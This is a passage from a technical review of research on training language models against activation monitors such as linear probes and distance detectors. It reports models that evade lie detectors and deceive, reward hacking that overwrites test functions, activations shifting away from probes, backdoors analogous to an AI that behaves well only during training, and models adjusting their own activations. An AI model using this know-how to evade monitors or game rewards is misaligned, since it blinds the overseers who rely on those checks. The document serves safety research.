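Mahalanobis++ and Llorente-Saguer's angle detector would miss the growth because both divide each activation by its length, so lengthening an activation without changing its direction leaves their scores unchanged. A Mahalanobis detector refitted without regularisation would also miss growth that scaled all activations by the same factor, because the covariance would grow to match.

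A refitted detector could separate harmful answers from harmless ones by activation length if activations grew more on the harmful answers. The published figures do not settle whether this happened, because they give a median over answers of both kinds. For the long run with the gradient, the researchers recorded only tokens below the length limit, so the true growth may have been larger. Even if a distance detector caught the growth, that would be evidence only about a model trained against a probe. A penalty that included the distance itself would discourage longer activations, and training would have to lower the score another way.

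### A gradient that penalises use of a concept

Some gradients through the activations do less damage. Fel and colleagues also tried to prevent sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on pairs of better and worse replies. This training normally makes the model more sycophantic, even though a language-model judge classifies fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic.

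Their penalty applied to the sycophancy direction's effect on the model's preference between the two replies, not to the sycophancy score itself. The model could therefore still represent sycophancy as long as it did not base its preference on it. Sycophancy stayed near its original level, and the model kept the other benefits of the training. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe remained perfect throughout.

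The monitoring figures come from one run, and the test replies were easy to tell apart because they followed a few fixed templates, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the answer stands. This kind of penalty also has no obvious equivalent for a distance detector, because it needs a direction for a known concept, and unfamiliarity in general has no single direction.

### Using the score to choose training examples

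Researchers can also use a monitor's score before training, to choose the examples the model learns from. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. No gradient passed through the probe. For comparison, they also picked replies with a text classifier.

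| Chosen by | Share of toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was 0.23 before training, so all three versions reduced it. Monitoring worked worst on the model trained with the text classifier rather than a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe detects. Another possibility is that new probes for the classifier version had fewer toxic replies to learn from, because that version produced the fewest.

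Wehner and Fritz also trained the model against a probe through gradients, adding the frozen probe's output to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Toxicity rose from 0.22 to 0.38 without this penalty and to 0.35 with it. The original probes' AUROC was 0.974 without a penalty, 0.958 with ten probes in the penalty, and 0.942 with one. Wehner and Fritz think the probe's scores fell for toxic and harmless replies alike, which would leave the ranking mostly intact but make the old threshold useless. Shire and Kim measured the same failure after ordinary updates.

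This is weak evidence, because there was only one run, the model was small, and the researchers measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three replies. The gradient penalty also barely changed the model's behaviour, so we learn little about how a penalty strong enough to change it noticeably would affect a probe.

### When lie detectors produce honesty

Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. The labels ranked lies that the detector missed above truthful answers, and lies that it caught below them. Models trained on these labels were either mostly honest or very deceptive, depending on the training method.

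Some models trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, provided the detector's recall (the share of lies it caught) was high enough or a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Models trained with DPO learned from fixed pairs of answers and had little chance to discover new kinds of lie. Their deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

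Recall matters partly because of the values Cundy and Gleave assigned: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With recall $p$, a random lie is worth $2 - 3p$ on average, which is less than the truth once $p$ exceeds one third. A model that discovers which lies the detector tends to miss can beat this average, so recall measured before training may overstate the protection the detector provides.

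The reported detector figures come from the original model's activations, not the trained models'. The evasion therefore came from the trained models writing lies that the original model's detector missed. This would be possible even if a frozen copy of the model supplied the activations, so it does not show that training moved the trained models' activations.

### Can a reward alone move the activations?

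Fel and colleagues found only modest damage to the original probe when no gradient passed through its score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and reduced the reward whenever a probe raised an alarm. They ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

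Most runs still ended in cheating. The models first found ways of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, the activations shifted too, so that for the same responses, the probe's score was on average 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe trained on examples of this particular cheat suppressed it, but in runs with new data orders, the scores still shifted by 0.32.

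This disagrees with earlier work. According to Wong and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models with deception probes and found that the models shifted their representations when training optimised directly against the probe, but not under an ordinary reward penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites the same work as evidence that the outcome depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the limits on how far the model may change.

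Differences in how the probes were tested may explain part of the difference from Goodfire's results. Fel and colleagues ran fixed texts from the original model or a public dataset through each trained model. Wong and colleagues tracked the probe on responses from training, which included the kinds of cheating that training had favoured. A probe could stay accurate on the fixed texts but become less accurate on responses that contain this cheating. The experiments also differed in task, model and penalty, so this explanation needs a direct test.

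Shifts in the embeddings disrupt a distance detector more easily than they disrupt a probe, so it is safer to assume that even a reward penalty will make the detector's reference set out of date.

### The dispute over training on model internals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz named the main objection in the title of a 2025 post, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the objection as the categorical view that developers should never train on interpretability signals. The worry is that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better. Developers would then lose their warning system and might mistake the lack of warnings for success. The frozen probes failed in this way, since the loss reached zero but the models stayed harmful.

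Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the programming experiments, argued in a February 2026 post that it is reasonable to study how to use model internals in training. According to the same paper, which agrees with him, Nanda thinks both the benefits of doing this and the risks to interpretability tools deserve more empirical research. This is a weaker claim than that developers should already train their products this way. The experiments support Nanda's claim insofar as their results depended on details that a blanket rule ignores, such as whether the gradient passes through the activations and whether the probe is updated.

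Fel and colleagues add that training would still affect monitors if developers avoided the technique, because developers already adjust rewards when they notice cheating, and this puts indirect pressure on whatever they used to notice it. Consistent with this argument, new probes performed poorly after Wehner and Fritz trained with a text classifier, though this result comes from a single run.

Much of the disagreement is about how far researchers can rely on refitting. New linear probes worked in almost all of these experiments, which supports the case for further study. But fitting them required hundreds of labelled examples of a behaviour that the researchers had already identified. If training hides one kind of misconduct and encourages another that nobody has described, there are no labels for fitting a new probe. A distance detector is meant for that situation, but after refitting it,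 a team cannot confirm that it still catches misconduct without examples of misconduct to test it on. This is a reason to be more cautious about training a model on a distance score than on a probe's score.

The experiments are also small compared with the training of commercial systems. Most used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the harmfulness runs lasted from 50 to 1,000 updates. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does not report how many repeat runs its main results are based on, and Goodfire's harmfulness results come from single runs. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their mostly favourable findings will hold for the largest models and longest training runs. Their long runs give some reason for doubt, because the original probe got much worse between 50 and 400 updates when the gradient passed through it.

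## Where monitored information goes when training pushes against a monitor

In most of the experiments that trained a model on a probe's score, the original probe got worse but a newly fitted one still worked, so the activations still contained the information. Fel and colleagues describe three things that can happen to information at a layer where training penalises it. It can move to another direction, where a new linear probe can find it. It can survive in a nonlinear form, which a more flexible probe can find but a linear one can't. Or it can disappear from the layer.

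They avoid the usual word for this, obfuscation, because it suggests an intent to conceal. Their evidence comes from probes, mostly on image models and very small networks. They did not test distance detectors, so the consequences for those detectors are calculated rather than observed.

### Why blocked information comes back

Fel and colleagues explain the movement with a two-layer linear network that is simple enough to analyse on paper. Its input has useful "core" features $c$ and one unwanted feature $u$, which also helps predict the target. In a bird classifier, $c$ might be the shape of the beak and $u$ the water in the background. An encoder turns the input into an activation, and a linear output layer with weights $w$ turns that into a prediction. Once the network has learned to use both features, the researchers delete the direction in which the encoder represents $u$ from every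 activation, then continue training. The deletion is the limiting case of a very strong penalty.

Write $W_u$ for the encoder weights that carry $u$ into the activation, $P$ for the projection that deletes the blocked direction, and $\delta$ for the prediction minus the target. During training, $W_u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, u]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,u]$ measures how closely the errors follow $u$. It is zero before the deletion, because a well-trained linear network has no error left that $u$ could explain. The deletion makes it non-zero by removing $u$'s contribution from the predictions. $Pw$, the part of the output layer that survives the deletion, is also non-zero, because the network uses it to read its core features. The encoder therefore starts encoding $u$ along $Pw$ at the first training step. The gradient along the blocked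 direction is exactly zero, so the old encoding does not change.

For example, let the target be $c + u$, where the two features are independent and each has variance 1. The encoder writes $c$ on the first axis and $u$ on the second, and the output layer adds them, so $w = (1, 1)$. Deleting the second axis reduces the prediction to $c$. The error is then $-u$, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,u] = -1$, and $Pw = (1, 0)$. A training step of size 0.1 adds $0.1u$ to the first axis, and the prediction becomes $c + 0.1u$. With enough steps, the prediction returns to $c + u$, with both features now on the first axis. The task still rewards using $u$ as much as before, and the deletion covers only one direction.

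The pull toward relying on $u$ is weaker when the core features can substitute for it. In a simplified version of the model where they explain 90% of the variance in $u$, the network at one point in training has recovered about 98% of the lost performance with only 53% of its former reliance on $u$. If training continues to the end, the reliance returns in full.

In residual networks, the same signal reaches every block below the deletion. In a language model, attention could also bring the information in from other tokens.

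Which direction the developers block also matters. A linear probe is fitted to detect $u$ accurately, so it leans away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. The direction in which activations move when $u$ changes can be quite different. Fel and colleagues estimate this second direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the feature. In a small residual network, deleting a least-squares probe's direction left $u$ perfectly readable by another linear probe and did not change the network's accuracy.

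### The Waterbirds experiments

Waterbirds is a collection of composite photographs that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which every water bird is over water and every land bird is over land. A classifier can therefore predict the training labels from either the bird or the background. The test images show each bird on both backgrounds, and the main measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

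The classifier was DINOv2, with all its weights trainable. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The researchers then estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and penalised the classifier for relying on that direction. The penalties raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, but differed greatly in their effect on the background information.

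When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the classifier's representation of the background moved away from that direction, as the two-layer model predicts. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps during training raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. When the direction was recomputed only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background increased again between updates.

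Some penalties led to erasure instead. One multiplied the classifier's sensitivity to the background direction by how far the activation lay along that direction. Training can make this product zero by making the classifier ignore the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. In practice, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, which is a case of feature collapse. The background stayed readable when the researchers penalised only the sensitivity, or when they kept the product but blocked the gradient through its second factor.

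"Erasure" overstates some of these results. In one set of DINOv2 runs, the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, which means much of the information was still there. The same penalty on a ResNet-50 left the background linearly readable throughout.

The nonlinear case came from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. Fel and colleagues applied it at block 9, a middle layer of DINOv2, and measured how well different probes could then detect the background.

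| Probe at block 9, after linear erasure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe, original or refitted | above 0.98 |

LEACE had made the two averages equal, but the activations for land and water still spread out in different directions. Later layers turned this difference back into a linear one, and within two layers both linear probes worked again. By contrast, when the researchers applied the penalties on reliance at the same block, the original linear probe stayed at 0.98 or better.

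These figures alone do not show that training moved the background into a nonlinear form. The original nonlinear probe also kept working, so the information it used may have been there from the start. The erasure method can also add information that a nonlinear probe can use. EleutherAI warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each example's true label removes everything a linear probe can extract but can increase what a nonlinear probe can extract, and advises against training networks on top of it.

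### How often the direction is recomputed

To find out what training contributes, Fel and colleagues built a residual network with seven inputs (six core features and $u$) and a nonlinear block on each side of the monitored layer. They trained it normally, deleted the direction of $u$, and trained it for 6,000 more steps, recomputing the deleted direction at different intervals.

The table shows how much of the variance in $u$ a linear probe could explain ($R^2$) late in training, and the network's accuracy just after the researchers deleted the current direction of $u$ once more. If accuracy stays near the best possible, the network is using $u$ in a form that linear deletion cannot remove.

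| Direction recomputed | Runs | Linear probe's $R^2$ | Accuracy after a new deletion | Best accuracy with $u$ | Best accuracy without $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Every 20, 50 or 100 steps | 1 per interval | 0.90 to 0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | 1 per interval | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

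When updates were rare, the network rebuilt a linear encoding that a new probe could read and a new deletion could remove. The deletion also removed some of the core features, because the rebuilt encoding lay along a direction the network already used for them. With updates every 10 steps or fewer, the network performed as if $u$ were still present. A linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variance in $u$.

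Fel and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. A linear encoding grows back quickly because the output layer can already decode it, while a nonlinear one grows slowly because the later block also has to learn to decode it. Frequent deletion keeps removing the linear encoding while the nonlinear one continues to grow.

Refitting every 20 steps gave different results in the two sets of runs. The encoding stayed linear in the single run, but in all five runs of the other set, the network first rebuilt a linear encoding and then switched to a nonlinear one after roughly 600 to 800 steps. How frequent refitting must be before it backfires therefore depends on the details of the set-up, and no particular interval carries over to a larger model.

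The nonlinear encoding was approximately the product of $u$ and a core feature. Such products arise easily. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is $a + b$, with $a$ from the core features and $b$ from $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + \max(|a|,|b|)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(b + \frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\right)$$

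Deleting the linear trace of $u$ removes the lone $b$ but leaves the last term, which has the sign of the product $ab$. Even in an untrained network, a nonlinear probe explained 94% to 95% of the variance in $u$ after the deletion. Training strengthened this nonlinear encoding, which was already present, and taught the next block to use it. When the researchers removed that block, so that a linear output layer read the activations directly, accuracy fell to chance.

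The LessWrong post *toy model of activation obfuscation* reports a similar result from a different small network, with twelve blocks and a probe refitted every two steps. A newly fitted linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62 at the probed layer, while probes at later layers worked well. Pushing activations along the feature's direction from the fourth layer onwards changed the output, which is evidence that the network was using the information. Penalising probes at several layers at once made it harder for the network to learn the task while keeping the probes' scores low.

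### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is "still monitorable" depends on the kind of monitor. Fel and colleagues define five levels, each letting developers change more of the original monitor than the last.

| Level | Monitor | Information moved to a new direction | Information in nonlinear form | Information erased from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe, unchanged | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
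| 2 | New linear probe at the same layer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | New nonlinear probe at the same layer | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | New probe at a different layer | Can work | Works after a later layer decodes it | Can work if another layer retains it |
| 5 | Separate model that reads the input or output | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first level can fail after a movement, but it does not always, because a probe may tolerate a large one. In one of the harmfulness runs, the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations rotated by about 50°, yet the original probe kept most of its accuracy. The experiments did not test erasure at levels 4 and 5, so those entries are inferences. A separate model can detect water in a photograph regardless of how the classifier uses it, but it cannot show whether the classifier relies on the water.

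Moving up a level requires labelled examples and a reason to suspect the current probe. After frequent refitting in the small network, a team that checked only with new linear probes would have concluded that $u$ was gone. A behavioural check revealed the problem, because the network performed better than it could have without $u$.

### What a distance detector would register

Distance detectors do not fit neatly into these levels. The calculations that follow are derivations from the analysis above, not measurements.

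A Mahalanobis detector uses a covariance matrix, so unlike a linear probe it can respond to how coordinates vary together, but whether it does depends on the reference set. Suppose $u$ is either +1 or −1 and the network stores it as a product with a standard normal core feature $c$. One coordinate of the activation is $c$, and the other is $0.8uc$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.6. Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 for either value of $u$, but their correlation is +0.8 when $u = +1$ and −0.8 when $u = -1$. Fel and colleagues found the same pattern of equal means and opposite correlations in their small network.

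If a group has the same mean as the reference set and covariance $S$, its average squared distance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the reference set. Suppose first that the reference set contains both groups in equal numbers. The two correlations then cancel, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, each group has an average squared distance of 2, and the detector cannot separate them.

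Now fit the detector to the group with $u = +1$ alone. That group still averages 2, while the other averages

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_+^{-1}\Sigma_-) = \frac{2 + 2 \times 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 9.1$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The activations, the network and the formula are the same in both cases, and only the choice of reference set determines whether the detector registers $u$.

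Even with the better reference set, the detector has an AUROC of only 0.70 and catches about 31% of the group with $u = -1$ at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe trained on labelled examples could reach an AUROC of 0.90 by multiplying the two coordinates. If 10% of the reference examples come from the wrong group, the averages fall from 2 and 9.1 to 1.7 and 5.1. An unfiltered reference set drawn from Goodfire's coding runs, where reward hacking was common, could come close to the case in which the detector detects nothing.

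High dimensions weaken the signal further. If the pair of coordinates sits among 4,094 others that carry no information about $u$, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to about 0.52. Raising it to 0.90 would take about 26 informative pairs.

More complicated encodings can defeat a Mahalanobis detector whatever its reference set. Suppose three coordinates each take the values +1 and −1, and $u$ is their product. The activations with $u = +1$ and those with $u = -1$ then have the same mean and covariance, because within each group every coordinate has mean zero and every pair is uncorrelated. Every activation therefore has the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean, $\sqrt{3}$. A nearest-neighbour detector fitted to one group would separate them easily, because each point of the other group lies 2 units from the nearest reference point. In thousands of dimensions, ordinary variation could hide that difference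 too.

Just moving the information can also hurt a distance detector, even after refitting. In the two-layer example, suppose that $u$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the reference set and that a bad case has $c = 0$ and $u = 3$. Before the deletion, $u$ has its own axis and the bad case scores 30. After training rebuilds $u$ on the axis that carries $c$, the refitted detector divides by the much larger variation of $c$, and the score drops to about 3. The score could drop less in a wider network, which has room to keep the features apart.

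### Where the account is uncertain

The small networks could not do their task well without $u$, so training had to preserve it in some form. Developers usually hope to penalise cheating in a task the model can also solve without cheating. The Countdown experiments used such a task, and new linear probes still worked there.

Larger models have not clearly shown the switch to a nonlinear form either. In the harmfulness runs, which included a probe refitted after every update, a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, and the gain was similar in models trained without any penalty for harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tried discarding the probe after every update and fitting a new one from scratch, and found that whether the probe was refitted at all mattered most. However, these runs were short, and the nonlinear form takes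 longer to develop.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information has gone. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes this point about its own attempts to remove signs of evaluation from models' activations. A probe at chance shows only that one type of classifier could not read one part of the network, and the behaviour may persist through another part. The result can also depend on the type of classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased attributes from text representations and then tried to recover them in several ways. On one dataset, where guessing would give 50.1% accuracy, a four-layer network recovered the attribute with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, so testing with the network alone would have underestimated the leak.

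*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cautions that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear probe can succeed through its own computation, whatever the representation makes available. A large enough probe might compute whether a piece of code cheats even if the model does not distinguish cheating code from other code. This may be acceptable for a monitor, since the alarm would still be correct, but it would not show that the model uses the information.

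Fel and colleagues say that their three outcomes account for everything they observed in the activations, but they don't claim that the list is complete. A model could also encode a concept in combinations of many features, or distribute it across layers or token positions. A probe or distance detector that reads one token at one layer would then capture only a fragment of the concept.

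## Deliberate opponents: what is proved and what is measured

Training can move information away from a monitor unintentionally, but opponents may also try to do this deliberately. An outsider can choose the inputs, a party with influence over training can shape the weights, and the model itself might adjust its activations while it runs. Mathematicians have proved results about the first two kinds of opponent, but only for idealised games. For the third, there are only measurements, nearly all made with probes or similar readings of single directions.

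### Outsiders who choose the inputs

Research on this problem began with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Networks that classify such images correctly proved hard to build, so researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

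Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the task is not much easier. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at radius $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

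1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

The search cannot come up empty when the detector is robust on $x$. The attacker moved at most $\epsilon/2$ away from $x$, so $x$ itself is within reach, and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but

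$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is still within the radius where the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label.

Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. One or two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But it can correct only one. If it receives 010, it decodes the message as 000, which is one change away, rather than 111, which is two away.

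The classifier is impractically slow because it has to search an enormous number of images. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual robust training method already makes a network perfectly robust on its training images, but not on new ones. So even a slow classifier would be surprising if it were far more robust than any known one. Readers can therefore check whether a claim of robust detection is plausible by comparing it with how well the best classifiers do at half the claimed radius.

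The results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined imply classifiers far better than the best known. One of the 12 is the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 20 steps out of 255. Even at 10 steps, the best known classifier reached only 59%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested a fixed set of attacks, which gives little evidence of how a detector performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Tramèr treats the reported results as worst-case estimates, though some of the researchers may not have meant them that way.

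None of this proves that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the radius. Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit this well, with one classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4 steps and one detector guaranteed 37% at 8.

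Applying the result to language models takes some care. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request, and there is no accepted distance between texts that tracks meaning. The plausibility check still seems useful. If a team pairs a classifier of harmful requests with a distance detector and claims that no rewording within some range gets past both, it is also claiming that, with unlimited computing power, it could correctly classify every rewording within half that range.

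### A party who shapes the weights

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an opponent who can set a model's weights freely to plant a backdoor. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, played with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
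2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, and on no more than a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has the function's full description and can sample any number of ordinary inputs. A distance detector is one possible defender of this kind.

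The defender has a chance because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose $f$ without seeing it. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose an $f$ that already treats the trigger as a special case, then plant the backdoor by moving the special case to another input. The defender would see a function with one odd input and could not tell whether anyone had tampered with it.

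With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(V\epsilon)\right)$$

where $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is close to certain only if $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/V$. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them this worst-case guarantee covers only extraordinarily rare backdoors.

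Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because the defender can learn from larger samples, and so predict better, while keeping most samples free of the backdoor's changes. The defender draws a sample of ordinary inputs with the given function's answers, learns a fresh function from it, and uses that function to predict the answer on the suspect input. After repeating this many times with new samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if it disagrees with the given function. If each sample has about $1/(5\epsilon)$ inputs, at least four in five samples contain nothing the backdoor has changed.

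That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The proof relies on obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The backdoor in the proof changes the circuit's output on a single input.

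Neural networks can compute such circuits, and a distance detector is an efficient algorithm. Therefore, no choice of layer, formula or reference set lets a distance detector catch every backdoor that someone with full control of the weights could plant.

### When unusual processing gives a backdoor away

One of the theorems is more encouraging for anomaly detection. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that, for trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is.

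Suppose the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in $2^{40}$, about a trillion. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the backdoored one gets a changed answer. This group must therefore be tiny, which requires the trigger's leaf to be at least 20 questions deep in at least one of the trees. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 gets that deep, so a leaf that deep almost certainly means a backdoor. Like a distance detector, this check measures only how unusual the processing of one input is, without running the tree on any others.

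The same paper includes a counterexample by Thomas Read for logical formulas, which combine inputs through "and" and "or" gates. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two inputs are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every input except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that switches on for only one in $2^{n-1}$ random settings of its $n$ inputs, and a defender could watch for it. Read found a formula that computes the same function but in which every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that examines gates one at a time would detect nothing unusual, even on the trigger.

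Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training and stops when it detects that training is over. They point out where the analogy fails. In the AI case, the bad behaviour comes from the architecture and the training data, so nothing picks the trigger at random. Defences that learn a fresh function are also unsatisfying, since a similar learning process produced the problem. Other differences help the defender. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like cryptographic obfuscation, and developers can inspect the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the hard case for circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could find the trigger easily.

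The game also assumes bad behaviour is rare, so the theorems give no guarantees for misbehaviour as common as the reward hacking in Goodfire's coding runs.

### Models that adjust their own activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They picked a direction in the embedding space and showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 depending on where its average activation fell along that direction. They then asked the model to imitate one label. In some trials the model wrote its own sentence, and in others the researchers supplied the sentence so that only the way the model processed it could vary.

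The models shifted their activations in the requested direction in both kinds of trial, but much less when they could not choose the words. They had the most control along a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, and along directions in which activations vary a lot. Control was generally greater in larger models and later layers. Ji-An and colleagues estimate that the controllable part of the space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the full activation space of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

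A controllable space this small would limit how much a model could lower its Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a model could set 128 coordinates exactly to the reference mean, which is far better control than anyone has measured. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 65.6, this would reduce the squared distance by about 128. An anomaly in the other directions with a score of 66.5 would drop to 65.5 and pass, while one with a score of 70 would drop only to 69.1. If the anomaly lay within the controllable directions, however, the model could remove it entirely. Some of the control that Ji-An and colleagues measured would raise the score instead, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes pushed activations beyond their usual range when it wrote its own sentences.

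In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey used a simpler design. Claude models were asked to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In both cases, the activations on the sentence aligned more with the direction for that word than with the directions for other words, and the alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as asking. All the models tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, behaved this way.

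In a separate experiment, Lindsey tested whether models notice changes to their activations by inserting the pattern for a concept into those of Opus 4.1. With the best choice of layer and strength, the model reported and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable and warns that the results may depend on the few prompts used.

### Is it control, or a good guess about the text?

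In Ji-An and colleagues' design, the labelled examples show what kind of sentence gets a 1, so a model could succeed by working out what to write, without any access to its activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that an outside observer could infer the target from the text alone. Lindsey adds that even when the sentence is supplied, the shift may be a by-product of the model preparing to write something similar to the examples, and concedes that the aquarium experiment has a milder form of the same problem. When Aoki and colleagues removed the examples and had models repeat a fixed sentence, they found no reliable control of activations.

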